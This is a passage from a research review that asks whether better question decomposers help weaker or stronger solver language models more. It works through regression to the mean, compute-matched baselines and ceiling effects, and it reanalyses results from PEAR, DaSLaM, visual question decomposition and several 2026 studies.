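The strong solver gains little in this example because B, its success rate with bad lists, is high. If every solver always failed with bad lists, B would be zero for all of them, and the gain from a better decomposer would keep rising with solver strength instead of peaking in the middle.

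Some capable solvers cope with imperfect plans. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) reports a test of GPT-OSS-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, on plans that called on software tools. Researchers made about a tenth of the tool steps vaguer, for example by changing "Search for files matching pattern" to "Find relevant files". With ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with tool calls, success fell only slightly, from 69.0 to 65.0 percent, with an uncertainty of 5 points on the second figure. The vaguer plans still had the right intent, however. With the paper's own search method, success fell further, from 79.7 to 72.0 percent.

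Wrong plans can lower a solver's accuracy. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026), one language model wrote plans for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter solver that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. Plans with the wrong mathematical strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, while plans with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. LLaDA evidently followed the strategy but took the numbers from the question. Depending on the test, plans also caused LLaDA to miss 8 to 55 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

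B can even exceed A. Suppose a solver answers 30 percent of questions correctly on its own, and it ignores lists that make no sense but works through every sensible one. If a sensible list has five steps and the solver gets each right 70 percent of the time, its accuracy is 17 percent with sensible lists (A) and 30 percent with the others (B). A better decomposer would lower this solver's score, because the solver would get more sensible lists and follow them instead of giving its more reliable direct answer.

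Accuracy alone may not distinguish this model from a fixed shift. In the three-solver example, the gains in log-odds are 0.86, 0.81 and 0.64, close enough to constant that the difference would be hard to detect with an ordinary test. A researcher can learn more by measuring A and B directly, using the same lists for every solver, some known to be good and some known to be bad.

### Measuring a gain against its own baseline

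So far the scores have been exact, but real scores include luck.

Suppose two solvers would each get half of all similar questions right, and dividing the questions into subquestions doesn't change that. On a test of 20 questions, one happens to get 8 right and the other 12. When they take the test again with subquestions, their earlier luck doesn't carry over, so each gets 10 right on average. The solver that looked weaker now appears to have gained 10 percentage points and the other to have lost 10, but only because their luck differed on the first test.

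Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove how large this effect is. Write the observed baseline as p + e, where p is the solver's true accuracy and e is luck. Write the observed gain as

Δ = g + βp + u − e.

Here g is a constant, u is the luck in the second score, and β is the real relationship between strength and gain. If β is negative, weaker solvers really gain more. The baseline's luck has a minus sign because the gain is the second score minus the baseline.

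Now draw the best-fitting line through a plot of gains against observed baselines. With many solvers, its slope approaches the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the baseline. True accuracy contributes βσₚ² to the covariance, where σₚ² is the variance of p. The baseline's luck contributes −σₑ², because e enters one quantity with a plus and the other with a minus. The second score's luck contributes nothing if it is independent. The slope is therefore

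(βσₚ² − σₑ²)/(σₚ² + σₑ²) = λβ − (1 − λ), where λ = σₚ²/(σₚ² + σₑ²).

Here λ is the share of the variation in baseline scores that reflects real differences. If strength has no effect on the gain, β is zero but the slope is still −(1 − λ), which is negative unless the scores contain no luck.

Suppose solvers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points (σₚ² = 0.04) and each solver is tested on 20 tasks. Near 50 percent accuracy, σₑ² = 0.5 × 0.5/20 = 0.0125, so λ = 0.04/0.0525 = 0.76 and the slope is −0.24. A solver with a baseline 40 points lower would then appear to gain almost 10 points more, even with no real effect. (Scores far from 50 percent vary less by chance, which would bring the slope nearer −0.2.) Yang and Shi note that an earlier check used 20 tasks per comparison to test the rule that teams of agents stop helping above about 45 percent single-agent accuracy.

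Larger tests mostly remove the false slope, which is about −0.03 with 200 questions per solver and below 0.005 in size with 1,319. Wu and colleagues' solvers also differed widely in strength, so this effect explains almost nothing in their results. It matters most in studies that compare many solvers of similar strength on short tests.

Using the same questions for both scores helps somewhat, because an easy batch of questions raises both. But the false slope disappears only if all the luck in the baseline carries over to the second score. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) distinguishes the arithmetic overlap between a baseline and a change from the effect of measurement error. Plotting the second score against the first, without calculating a gain, removes the overlap, but error in the baseline still flattens the line, which again suggests that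 low scorers improve more.

The better remedy is to measure strength on different questions. The luck in the new measure is unrelated to the luck in the gain, so the slope becomes λ′β, where λ′ is the new measure's reliability. This can make a real effect look smaller but cannot create one. In simulations of 18 comparisons with no real effect, Yang and Shi found a false decline 20 percent of the time when they used the solver's own baseline, and 7 percent when they used its scores in other subject areas. However, a solver's strength in other areas may be a poor guide to its strength in this one.

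Medical researchers met the same problem decades earlier. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, recount that many drug trials appeared to show larger effects in patients with very high blood pressure, and that the pattern disappeared under suitable analysis. They recommend repeated measurements where possible. When only two measurements are available, they found that a correction called Blomqvist's method worked well in simulations. It adds k to the observed slope and divides the result by 1 − k, where k is the share of variation due to measurement error. Since k equals 1 − λ, this reverses the formula above. In the 20-task example, (−0.24 + 0.24)/0.76 gives zero. The method needs an accurate value of k. Researchers can estimate k by running each solver more than once, but repeats on the same questions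 don't capture the chance variation from which questions were chosen.

Individual questions show the same behaviour. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared two pairs of language models and found that questions with low accuracy before the change mostly improved, while those with high accuracy mostly got worse. This pattern does not explain every change, since different subjects declined in each pair. Still, counting the earlier errors that a solver corrects after decomposition will overstate the benefit, because some would have disappeared on a second attempt without decomposition.

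### Dividing a question also buys more computation

A two-stage solver generates more text than one that answers directly, and generating more text often helps by itself. Liu and colleagues compared several prompting methods using only GPT-4o-mini, including direct answering, chain of thought, and plan-and-execute, which writes a plan and then carries out the steps in separate calls.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan-and-execute | Plan-and-execute minus chain of thought |
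|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.8 | 93.5 | 92.5 | −1.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 17.1 | 50.1 | 52.1 | +2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.6 | 86.2 | 82.5 | −3.7 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 60.3 | 63.2 | 63.0 | −0.2 |
| Trivia Creative Writing, 5 questions | 46.5 | 49.6 | 62.5 | +12.9 |

On GSM8K, plan-and-execute scores 60 points higher than direct answering but one point lower than chain of thought. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from letting the model write out its working, which needs no separate decomposition.

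The results differ on Trivia Creative Writing, where the model has to write a story that includes the answers to several trivia questions. Chain of thought adds only 3 points to the direct score, while plan-and-execute adds 16. Separate calls may help here because the model attempts each trivia question separately. But plan-and-execute also used about ten times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most. The test does not show how much of the extra 13 points a single-call method could have gained with the same number of tokens.

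Extra computation can also distort comparisons between solvers. A reasoning model's single-stage score already includes the benefit of reasoning at length, while the score of an older or smaller model that answers in a few words includes none of it. Dividing the question would then seem to help the weaker model more, even if the subquestions themselves helped neither model.

The gain from a better decomposer does not depend on the single-stage score, but it may still partly reflect extra generated text, since a better decomposer may write more subquestions or prompt longer answers.

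### What counts as a fair baseline?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a way to separate the two sources of improvement in systems with several agents. The method sorts baselines into four categories:

- A is a single greedy pass, in which the model takes its most probable next token at every step.
- B combines several independent answers from the same model, usually by majority vote.
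- C gives both systems the same limit on some resource, such as tokens, calls or money.
- D compares accuracy across a range of costs.

The reasoning behind them is an accounting identity. If a complex system scores p₁, a direct answer scores p₀, and the best simple use of the same computation scores f, then

p₁ − p₀ = (p₁ − f) + (f − p₀).

The first bracket is what the system's structure adds, and the second is what the computation adds. With chain of thought as a stand-in for f, GPT-4o-mini's gain on GSM8K splits into −1.0 points from planning and 60.7 points from written working. The true f is at least as high as the score of any simple method that fits within the budget. So if chain of thought used no more compute than the planning system, this split may overstate planning's contribution but can't understate it.

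Crediting a system with a gain therefore requires comparing it with a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question. A baseline that did equally well using no more of that resource than the system is enough to rule out a gain.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the scheme to nine published studies. Some reported both a greedy and a sampled baseline, which allowed 72 direct comparisons. Switching from the greedy to the sampled baseline lowered the multi-agent systems' relative score by 3.6 points on average. In 53 of the 123 cases where a multi-agent system had beaten a greedy pass, it no longer had a lead. Many of those leads were already small enough to be noise.

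In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, debate produced a gain or a loss depending on what it was compared with. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer scored 67.0 percent, a debate among five copies of the model scored 71.5, and a simple vote among five answers scored 74.7. The debate was 4.5 points ahead of the single answer but about 3 behind the vote, even though the vote used only the answers the copies gave before debating.

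Debate differs from decomposition because every copy works on the whole question. Six of the nine studies were also sceptical audits, so their average is weak evidence of how often multi-agent systems help in general. The need for a fair baseline still applies to decomposition, because a gain from dividing a question means little until we know how well the same solver could do with the same number of tokens and no subquestions.

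### How ceilings create apparent thresholds

Researchers sometimes report that decomposition or teamwork helps up to a certain level of ability and then stops helping. They could report the same pattern if the benefit shrank gradually as ability increased.

With a fixed shift of d = 1 and a test of 200 questions, a solver at 88 percent gains 7.2 points, about 2.6 standard errors if the two scores are independent. A solver at 95 percent gains 3.1 points, about 1.7 standard errors. By the usual standard of two standard errors, only the first gain is significant. Decomposition helps both solvers equally, but the stronger one has less room to improve, so the second result does not show that decomposition stops working somewhere above 90 percent.

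A fixed shift never makes a solver worse, but dividing a task usually has costs, such as lost information or answers in the wrong format. Suppose that a fraction c of otherwise correct answers go wrong in this way. A solver with baseline accuracy p then breaks even when

p = ((1 − c)eᵈ − 1)/(eᵈ − 1).

With d = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the break-even point is 49 percent. A solver at 30 percent gains 3 points and one at 70 percent loses 6.5. Gains turn into losses because the harm from decomposition begins to exceed the benefit, not because a solver's abilities change abruptly at 49 percent.

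Recording only whether each solver gained or lost makes the change look sharper, because +0.5 and +20 both count as gains and −0.5 counts as a loss. Yang and Shi therefore treat such counts as secondary evidence.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a threshold another way. If a process corrects a share f of wrong answers and changes a share b of right answers to wrong ones, a solver with baseline accuracy p changes in accuracy by (1 − p)f − pb, which is zero at p = f/(f + b). Setting f/b to 0.82 puts the break-even point at 45 percent. But that value was chosen to match the reported rule, so the match is not evidence that the process works this way. A search of the nine studies' data found no break at any particular level. Baseline accuracy is also confounded with the choice of benchmark, since low scores tend to come from hard tests and high scores from easy ones. An apparent effect of solver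 strength may therefore be a difference between tests.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Solver that gains most from a better decomposer | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of errors removed | The weakest | The share stays constant on easy and hard tests |
| Fixed shift in log-odds | One just below 50% | A harder test moves the largest gain to a stronger solver |
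| Usable decompositions | One with a large A − B | Raising a weak solver's per-step accuracy, with a calculator for example, increases its gain |
| Capacity hypothesis | The strongest, until the ceiling intervenes | A weak solver fails to use subquestions that it can answer correctly one at a time |
| Dependence on the given list | The weakest | Bad subquestions push a weak solver furthest below its single-stage score |
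| Luck in the baseline | Apparently the weakest | The pattern fades on longer tests, or when other questions measure strength |
| Extra computation | Little effect, but inflates the gain from dividing | The gain from dividing shrinks against chain of thought or voting at equal cost |

Several of these can operate at once. Low per-step accuracy and the capacity hypothesis are the hardest to separate, because both leave a weak solver with a small gain. To distinguish them, researchers can give the solver each subquestion separately, with correct answers to any earlier ones, and record how often it succeeds. If it gets 80 percent of the steps right in a three-step list, it should complete about 51 percent of lists when it relies on its own earlier answers. If it completes about that many, its errors on individual steps explain the failures. If it completes only 30 percent, it is losing another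 21 points somewhere between answering the subquestions and using the answers, which is the loss the capacity hypothesis describes.

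## Does a better decomposer help weak solvers more than strong ones?

Testing the claim directly requires pairing each of at least two decomposers with each of at least two solvers. Wu and colleagues did this in their own test, and the middle solver gained most. In the other such tests below, no weak solver clearly gained more from a better decomposer than a strong one did. In the clearest result, from a test of Gemini models, the stronger solver gained more.

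### Which model matters more is a different question

Most papers with such a grid examine which of the two models matters more, because a developer who can afford only one large model wants to know whether to use it as the decomposer or the solver. Comparing the average gain from upgrading each one answers that question. The claim about weak solvers is instead about how the gain from upgrading the decomposer changes with the solver, which statisticians call an interaction.

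We can answer both questions from a single grid of model pairings. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on 84 tasks, such as updating a rent payment or finding a time in a calendar. The decomposer (the paper's "planner") splits the request into subtasks, and the solver (its "executor") carries them out with software tools. The success rates below, in percent, are for four pairings of Gemini models.

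| Decomposer | Gemini 2.0 Flash as solver | Gemini 2.5 Flash as solver | Gain from the better solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.6 | 33.8 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.6 | 69.0 | +20.4 |
| **Gain from the better decomposer** | **+19.0** | **+35.1** | |

Upgrading the decomposer mattered more than upgrading the solver, adding 27 points on average compared with 12. The stronger solver gained about 16 points more from the better decomposer than the weaker solver did. This interaction is the difference between the two gains in the bottom row.

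Whether the decomposer matters more than the solver is a separate question from whether it helps weak solvers more. If the better decomposer had added 27 points for both solvers, it would have mattered just as much without helping the weaker one more. Which matters more also depends on the size of each upgrade. Here the decomposer went from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, while the solver went only to 2.5 Flash. With 2.5 Flash as the upgrade for each, the average gain is 21 points from the decomposer and 14 from the solver.

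### When the decomposer directs the work

In PEAR, the decomposer can read the state of the bank account, calendar or message channel before it plans. After the solver has acted, the decomposer can check the state again and revise the plan. Dong and colleagues tested four families of models in this setup. For each family, the next table compares how much two solvers gain from the same change of decomposer.

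| Change of decomposer | Weaker solver's gain | Stronger solver's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash: +19.0 | 2.5 Flash: +35.1 | +16.2 |
| GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano: +14.6 | GPT-5-mini: +20.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | V3: −1.2 | R1: +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 3.7: +0.7 | Sonnet 4: −4.4 | −5.0 |

The Gemini difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Dong and colleagues ran each pairing five times and give an uncertainty for each score, but they call it a standard error in one place and a standard deviation in another. If we treat it as a standard error, which is the more cautious reading, the Gemini difference is about 2.7 standard errors, the Claude difference about 2, and the other two about 1 or less.

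The stronger Gemini solver also gained more when the gains are measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. The better decomposer raised the log-odds of success by 0.81 for the weaker solver and 1.47 for the stronger one, whereas a fixed shift would have raised both equally. The result fits the model in which only some decompositions are usable. With the poor decomposer, both solvers succeeded about 30 percent of the time, so being a better solver hardly helped. With the good one, the stronger solver had plans it could carry out, while the weaker solver still often failed. Most of the stronger solver's extra gain came from replacing the worst decomposer. Switching the decomposer from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash added 11 percentage points for the weaker solver and 31 for the stronger, while switching from 2.5 Flash to 2.5 Pro added 8 and 5.

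In the GPT-5 row, whether the weaker solver gained more depends on what "weaker" means. GPT-5-mini is the larger product, but as a solver it scored below GPT-5-nano with all three decomposers: 48.7 against 57.7 with nano decomposing, 70.2 against 71.8 with mini, and 69.4 against 72.3 with GPT-5. GPT-5-mini gained more from a better decomposer, and it is the stronger solver by product tier but the weaker one by baseline accuracy. The difference in gains is small enough to be chance.

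The Claude row is also a poor test because changing the decomposer did not help Sonnet 4. Opus 4.1 was the more capable model, but Sonnet 4 did best with its own plans, at 84.9 percent.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak decomposer hurts performance more than a weak solver does, and that the choice of solver matters relatively little when the decomposer is strong. The second conclusion holds for the GPT-5 models, where three solvers scored within about 4 points of each other with the best decomposer. It doesn't hold for Gemini, where a better solver added 20 points with the best decomposer and only 4 with the worst.

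### When the decomposer takes over the solver's work

A decomposer can have an even larger role and do part of the solver's job. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the decomposer, called an "orchestrator", hands out subtasks to sub-agents that search the web, run code or read files. The orchestrator then reads their results, decides what to do next and writes the final answer.

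The experiment tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need tools. The models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before acting. Switching it on improves the decomposer without changing the model's size. The scores below are for an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters.

| Size of sub-agents | Orchestrator thinking off | Orchestrator thinking on | Gain |
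|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9 | 23.0 | **+15.1** |
| 8 billion | 12.7 | 23.0 | +10.3 |
| 32 billion | 13.3 | 23.6 | +10.3 |

The smallest, weakest sub-agents gained most, as Wu and colleagues claimed. The pattern also holds in log-odds, with gains of 1.25, 0.72 and 0.70. But in percentage points, their gain was larger by only 4.8 points, or eight questions, and the standard error of that difference is about 5.7 points if the scores are independent.

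Even if weak solvers' larger gain is real, it probably does not mean that they make better use of subquestions. With thinking on, the orchestrator delegated less. Its average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, and to zero on AIME because it solved those competition mathematics problems in its own reasoning. The size of a sub-agent matters little if it has little to do. A weak solver then appears to gain most because the better decomposer does more of its work.

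Żywot and colleagues also switched thinking on and off in the sub-agents, keeping every model at 8 billion parameters. This gives a small grid of results for each of five benchmarks, where sub-agents with thinking on count as the stronger solvers.

| Benchmark | Gain from orchestrator thinking, sub-agents not thinking | Gain from orchestrator thinking, sub-agents thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tool use) | +10.3 | +9.0 |
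| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +16.2 | +16.7 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | +35.0 | +30.0 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| HLE (expert questions) | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The averages are 12.8 and 11.4 points, so there is almost no interaction. The largest difference, on AIME, is three questions out of 60.

The paper describes its systems as limited by the orchestrator's capacity, but most of the evidence concerns the orchestrator's thinking rather than its size. Enlarging a thinking orchestrator from 8 to 32 billion parameters helped only moderately. In one comparison, where the orchestrator and its 8-billion-parameter sub-agents all had thinking turned on, the larger orchestrator scored lower than the smaller one, at 21.2 percent versus 24.8 percent.

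### When the decomposer writes the plan once

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which model matters more. They tested all nine decomposer-solver pairings of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 617 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The decomposer wrote a plan listing the subtasks and their dependencies. The solver then worked through the subtasks, receiving the original problem and the earlier results with each one.

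Accuracy generally rose with the size of either model, but much faster with the size of the solver. Enlarging only the solver raised accuracy almost as much as enlarging both. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a strong solver and a decomposer that can follow basic instructions. They do not report whether the gain from a larger decomposer depended on the solver's size, so their analysis does not show whether weak solvers benefit more.

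Some of the benefit of a better decomposer in this setting may come from correct formatting, which would help any solver. The plan had to be in JSON, a strict format that other software can read. In a related comparison, ordinary decomposers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both specialized in mathematics, often failed to produce a valid plan. At those sizes, versions trained to reason at length made far fewer such errors, but at 14 billion parameters the reasoning version made more than the ordinary one.

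The solver mattered more in Liu's experiment, while the decomposer mattered more in PEAR and in Żywot's system, most likely because the decomposer had a different job. In Liu's experiment, it never receives results and has no information that the solver lacks. The solver has the whole problem, so it can work around a poor plan, and it has to do all the mathematics. In the other two systems, the decomposer collects results and decides what happens next, so its mistakes affect everything that follows.

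Dong and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this by comparing versions of PEAR in which the models could or could not remember earlier steps of the same task. Giving memory to the decomposer alone raised success by 11 to 34 points across nine pairings. Giving it to the solver as well usually added little. A decomposer that can follow a task's progress therefore helps much more than one that cannot, even when the model is the same. Still, the studies also differ in their tasks and models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the decomposer's role.

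### One trained decomposer with several solvers

An older system falls between these designs. Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, trained a 13-billion-parameter decomposer called DaSLaM. The solver first tries the whole problem. DaSLaM then writes subquestions aimed at the mistakes in that attempt, and the solver answers them one by one before trying the problem again. DaSLaM bases its subquestions on one attempt and does not revise them as the solver answers.

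DaSLaM first learned to imitate subquestions written by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when the solver reached the right answer and for intermediate signs of quality, such as covering the quantities in the problem and asking for operations in the right order.

Juneja and colleagues compared two decomposers, DaSLaM and text-davinci-003, each with a weak solver (LLaMA-13B) and a strong one (text-davinci-003). AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and the MATH figures below are simple averages over seven topics.

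| Test | Solver | text-davinci-003 as decomposer | DaSLaM as decomposer | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | LLaMA-13B | 20.4 | 22.0 | +1.6 | 0.10 |
| AQuA | text-davinci-003 | 45.4 | 54.5 | +9.1 | 0.37 |
| MATH | LLaMA-13B | 3.9 | 4.9 | +1.0 | 0.24 |
| MATH | text-davinci-003 | 21.5 | 27.0 | +5.6 | 0.31 |

The strong solver gained five to six times as many points as the weak one on both tests. On MATH, however, the two solvers' gains in log-odds are close, so the difference in points mostly reflects LLaMA-13B's very low starting score. The MATH scores give little reason to think that LLaMA-13B was worse at using the subquestions.

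The AQuA scores differ on both scales, but they are weak evidence about LLaMA-13B. Each problem has five options, so guessing gets about 20 percent right. With chain-of-thought prompting and no decomposer, LLaMA-13B scored 17.7 percent. A solver that scores near chance shows almost no ability that a decomposer could improve. The strong solver may also have had an advantage, because DaSLaM learned from subquestions that text-davinci-003 had written. GPT-3.5 had a similar advantage in Wu and colleagues' test.

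Juneja and colleagues also tested a version of DaSLaM that was not given the solver's first attempt. Including the attempt raised average accuracy on MATH by 0.7 points for LLaMA-13B, 1.4 for LLaMA-33B and 3.8 for text-davinci-003. They observe that this feedback usually matters more for larger solvers, but the gains in log-odds are 0.15, 0.26 and 0.20, which show no steady trend.

Decomposing AQuA problems with DaSLaM also gave stronger solvers larger gains over chain of thought, from 4.3 points for LLaMA-13B to 6.8 for LLaMA-33B and 12.9 for text-davinci-003. Part of these gains may come from the extra attempt and longer output, which the chain-of-thought baseline lacked.

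### Do better decomposers correct more errors or introduce fewer?

*PEAR* and the Qwen studies report only total scores, so they cannot show whether a better decomposer corrects more of a solver's errors or misleads it less often. *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (2023) counts these two effects separately for questions about images.

The decomposer writes one simpler question about what is visible in the image. For "is the banana ripe enough to eat?", it might write "is the banana yellow?" The solver, a model that can process images, answers this question, then uses that answer as context for answering the original one. The paper reports the share of wrong answers that this corrects (f in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula) and the share of right answers that it turns wrong (b). For baseline accuracy p, the gain from dividing is again (1 − p)f − pb.

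The next table applies this to VQA-Introspect, a set of about 23,000 visual reasoning questions. The two solvers are versions of the BLIP-2 model with about 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the decomposers are FLAN-T5 language models of three sizes. In the last row, people wrote the subquestions. Gains are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Decomposer | 3B solver: corrected | 3B solver: introduced | 3B solver: gain | 11B solver: corrected | 11B solver: introduced | 11B solver: gain |
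|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million parameters | 39.8 | 19.3 | −6.2 | 43.7 | 21.9 | −7.6 |
| 3 billion | 39.2 | 10.2 | +0.7 | 46.1 | 11.9 | +0.7 |
| 11 billion | 41.9 | 12.1 | −0.2 | 46.2 | 16.2 | −2.6 |
| People | 51.5 | 8.4 | +4.8 | 58.5 | 10.5 | +4.6 |

For the smaller solver, the 3-billion-parameter decomposer corrected no more errors than the smallest decomposer did, but it introduced only about half as many. Across seven sets of questions, each additional billion parameters in the decomposer was associated with a drop of about 0.7 points in the rate of introduced errors and a rise of only 0.2 points in the rate of corrected ones. The data fit this trend only loosely, and in the table the 11-billion-parameter decomposer introduced more errors for both solvers than the 3-billion-parameter one did.

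So a larger decomposer was better mostly because it did less harm, as with Vicuna on DROP. If this is common, the solver that bad subquestions mislead most will gain the most from a better decomposer, and that isn't necessarily the weakest solver. Here, every decomposer in the table misled the larger solver more than the smaller one.

Replacing the smallest decomposer with people raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points for the smaller solver and 12.1 for the larger. This is a weak test of whether better decomposition helps weaker solvers more, because the two solvers started from almost the same accuracy on these questions, 77.9 and 78.2 percent.

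Even human-written subquestions turned about 8 percent of the smaller solver's right answers into wrong ones. The paper takes this as a sign of "limited capacity to reason from decompositions", which is close to Wu and colleagues' hypothesis. Some of those changes may have a simpler cause, since adding any text to a prompt can change an answer the solver was unsure of.

### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 vary the decomposer but keep the solver fixed, so they can measure how much a better plan helps that solver but not whether another would gain more. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) used Qwen3-Coder-30B as the solver on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that the source of the plan made a large difference.

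| Source of the plan | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 |
| The solver itself | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2 to 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

Replacing the solver's own plan with Sonnet's added 9.6 points. The decomposer could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing a plan, so a good plan could include both subquestions and facts about the code that the solver had not found. The solver had the same limit when it wrote its own plan, so the extra points reflect better use of those turns rather than simply more exploration.

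A model 16 times larger than the solver, from the same family, added only one point over the solver's own plan, and Opus, the more capable Claude model, helped less than Sonnet. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may have suited this solver better. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) likewise found that training a decomposer around its solver can work better than training it to copy reference subgoals. If plans can suit particular solvers, a decomposer's quality depends partly on the solver, and results from a grid of decomposers and solvers may reflect how well the models match as well as how strong they are.

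*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) found no detectable difference between decomposers in timed games of the board game Risk. Results had differed considerably when each company's system both planned and played. When Gemini, GPT-5.5, Claude and Kimi only planned, and Gemini Flash carried out every plan, their results over 32 games were consistent with equal ability (p ≈ 0.82). So few games could easily miss a moderate difference, but the result suggests that much of the earlier difference came from carrying out plans.

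*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tests GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all nine pairings of planner and solver, on web tasks and with four plan formats. According to *Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it found that performance depends on both the format and the pairing. This does not necessarily show that a better decomposer helps weaker solvers more. The three models come from different companies and have no obvious order of strength, so the pairing effect may only mean that some models follow each other's plans better.

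## Do stronger solvers gain less from having their work divided at all?

Most of the grids above compare good decomposers with poor ones and omit each solver's score with no decomposer. Measured against that score, the gain from dividing the work usually shrinks in percentage points as solvers get stronger, and some strong solvers score lower when their work is divided. But the largest differences in gain between weak and strong solvers come from systems in which ordinary code does part of the solver's work, so they are weak evidence about how well a weak solver uses subquestions.

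### Early results in question answering

A 2022 experiment by Patel and colleagues suggested that solvers of very different sizes could benefit from human-written subquestions. They reported improvements of 24 percent for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and 29 percent for a version of RoBERTa, a reading model several hundred times smaller. However, a calculator did some of the arithmetic, and the smaller model's slightly larger gain means little with only 50 questions from each dataset.

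*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2023) varied how much training the solver had on the task. In machine reading, a model answers questions about a passage it is given. Subquestions raised scores by several points when models had seen only a few examples, but no longer helped and sometimes did harm once models had trained on a few hundred or more. The paper concludes that models learn to divide such questions implicitly, even from limited data. Scores alone cannot confirm this, but it would explain why a solver trained on the task gains little from a separate decomposer.

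### When code takes over part of the work

The widest gap between weak and strong solvers comes from *Decompose, Don't Expand*, which tested a system that edits 3D scenes. For a request such as "make the chairs red", the system has to find the right objects, choose an operation and fill in values such as the colour. In the undivided version, the model writes the whole edit from a prompt that lists the available objects and operations. In the divided version, a program finds the objects and chooses the operation, and the model fills in the values. The scores below are percentages of 88 test items.

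| Solver | Model writes the whole edit | Program does part of it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion parameters | 27 | 85 | **+58** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 71 | 88 | +17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 64 | 86 | +22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 72 | 88 | +16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 77 | 89 | +12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83 | 86 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84 | 89 | +5 |
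| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81 | 89 | +8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89 | 90 | +1 |

The gain also shrinks when measured in log-odds, from 2.7 for the smallest solver to 0.1 for Fable, so a ceiling effect cannot be the whole explanation.

The program accounts for most of the pattern. It chose both the objects and the operation for nearly every edit, so all nine solvers got the same 86 percent on choosing operations, which is the program's accuracy. If a program with accuracy c takes over a part that a solver got right with probability p, the score on that part changes by c − p. The gain then falls by one point for every point of the solver's own accuracy, regardless of how well the solver uses subquestions.

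Dividing the work gave Fable a net gain of one item out of 88, while the smallest solver gained 51. Fable gained five items on finding objects but lost one on filling in values and three on choosing the operation. It had chosen the right operation in all 22 items that tested this, while the program did so in 19.

The parts the solver still did are a better guide to the gain from dividing the work. On naming unlabelled shapes, which remained entirely the solver's job, eight of the nine solvers scored the same as before and Haiku lost one item. The solver also still filled in values, but the program now settled everything else. On that part, the smallest solver rose from 15 to 19 correct out of 22, while Fable fell from 21 to 20. This fits the idea that weaker solvers gain more, but it rests on a gain of four items by one very small model, which also had trouble producing readable edits.

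The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The paper tested four of the solvers with a bare prompt, which described the scene but did not list the names and operations that the system accepts. Measured from that baseline, the 1.5-billion-parameter model and Fable each gained 33 points, Sonnet gained 36 and Haiku 43. For the Claude models, most of this gain came from listing the names and operations, before the work was divided.

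### Harnesses that strong models build for weaker ones

A programmer wrote the code for the scene editor, but a strong model can also write it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong "builder" models to write a harness, the prompts and programs that surround a solver. Each builder saw 5 percent of the questions from four benchmarks about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The team then tested the harness on 3,900 questions.

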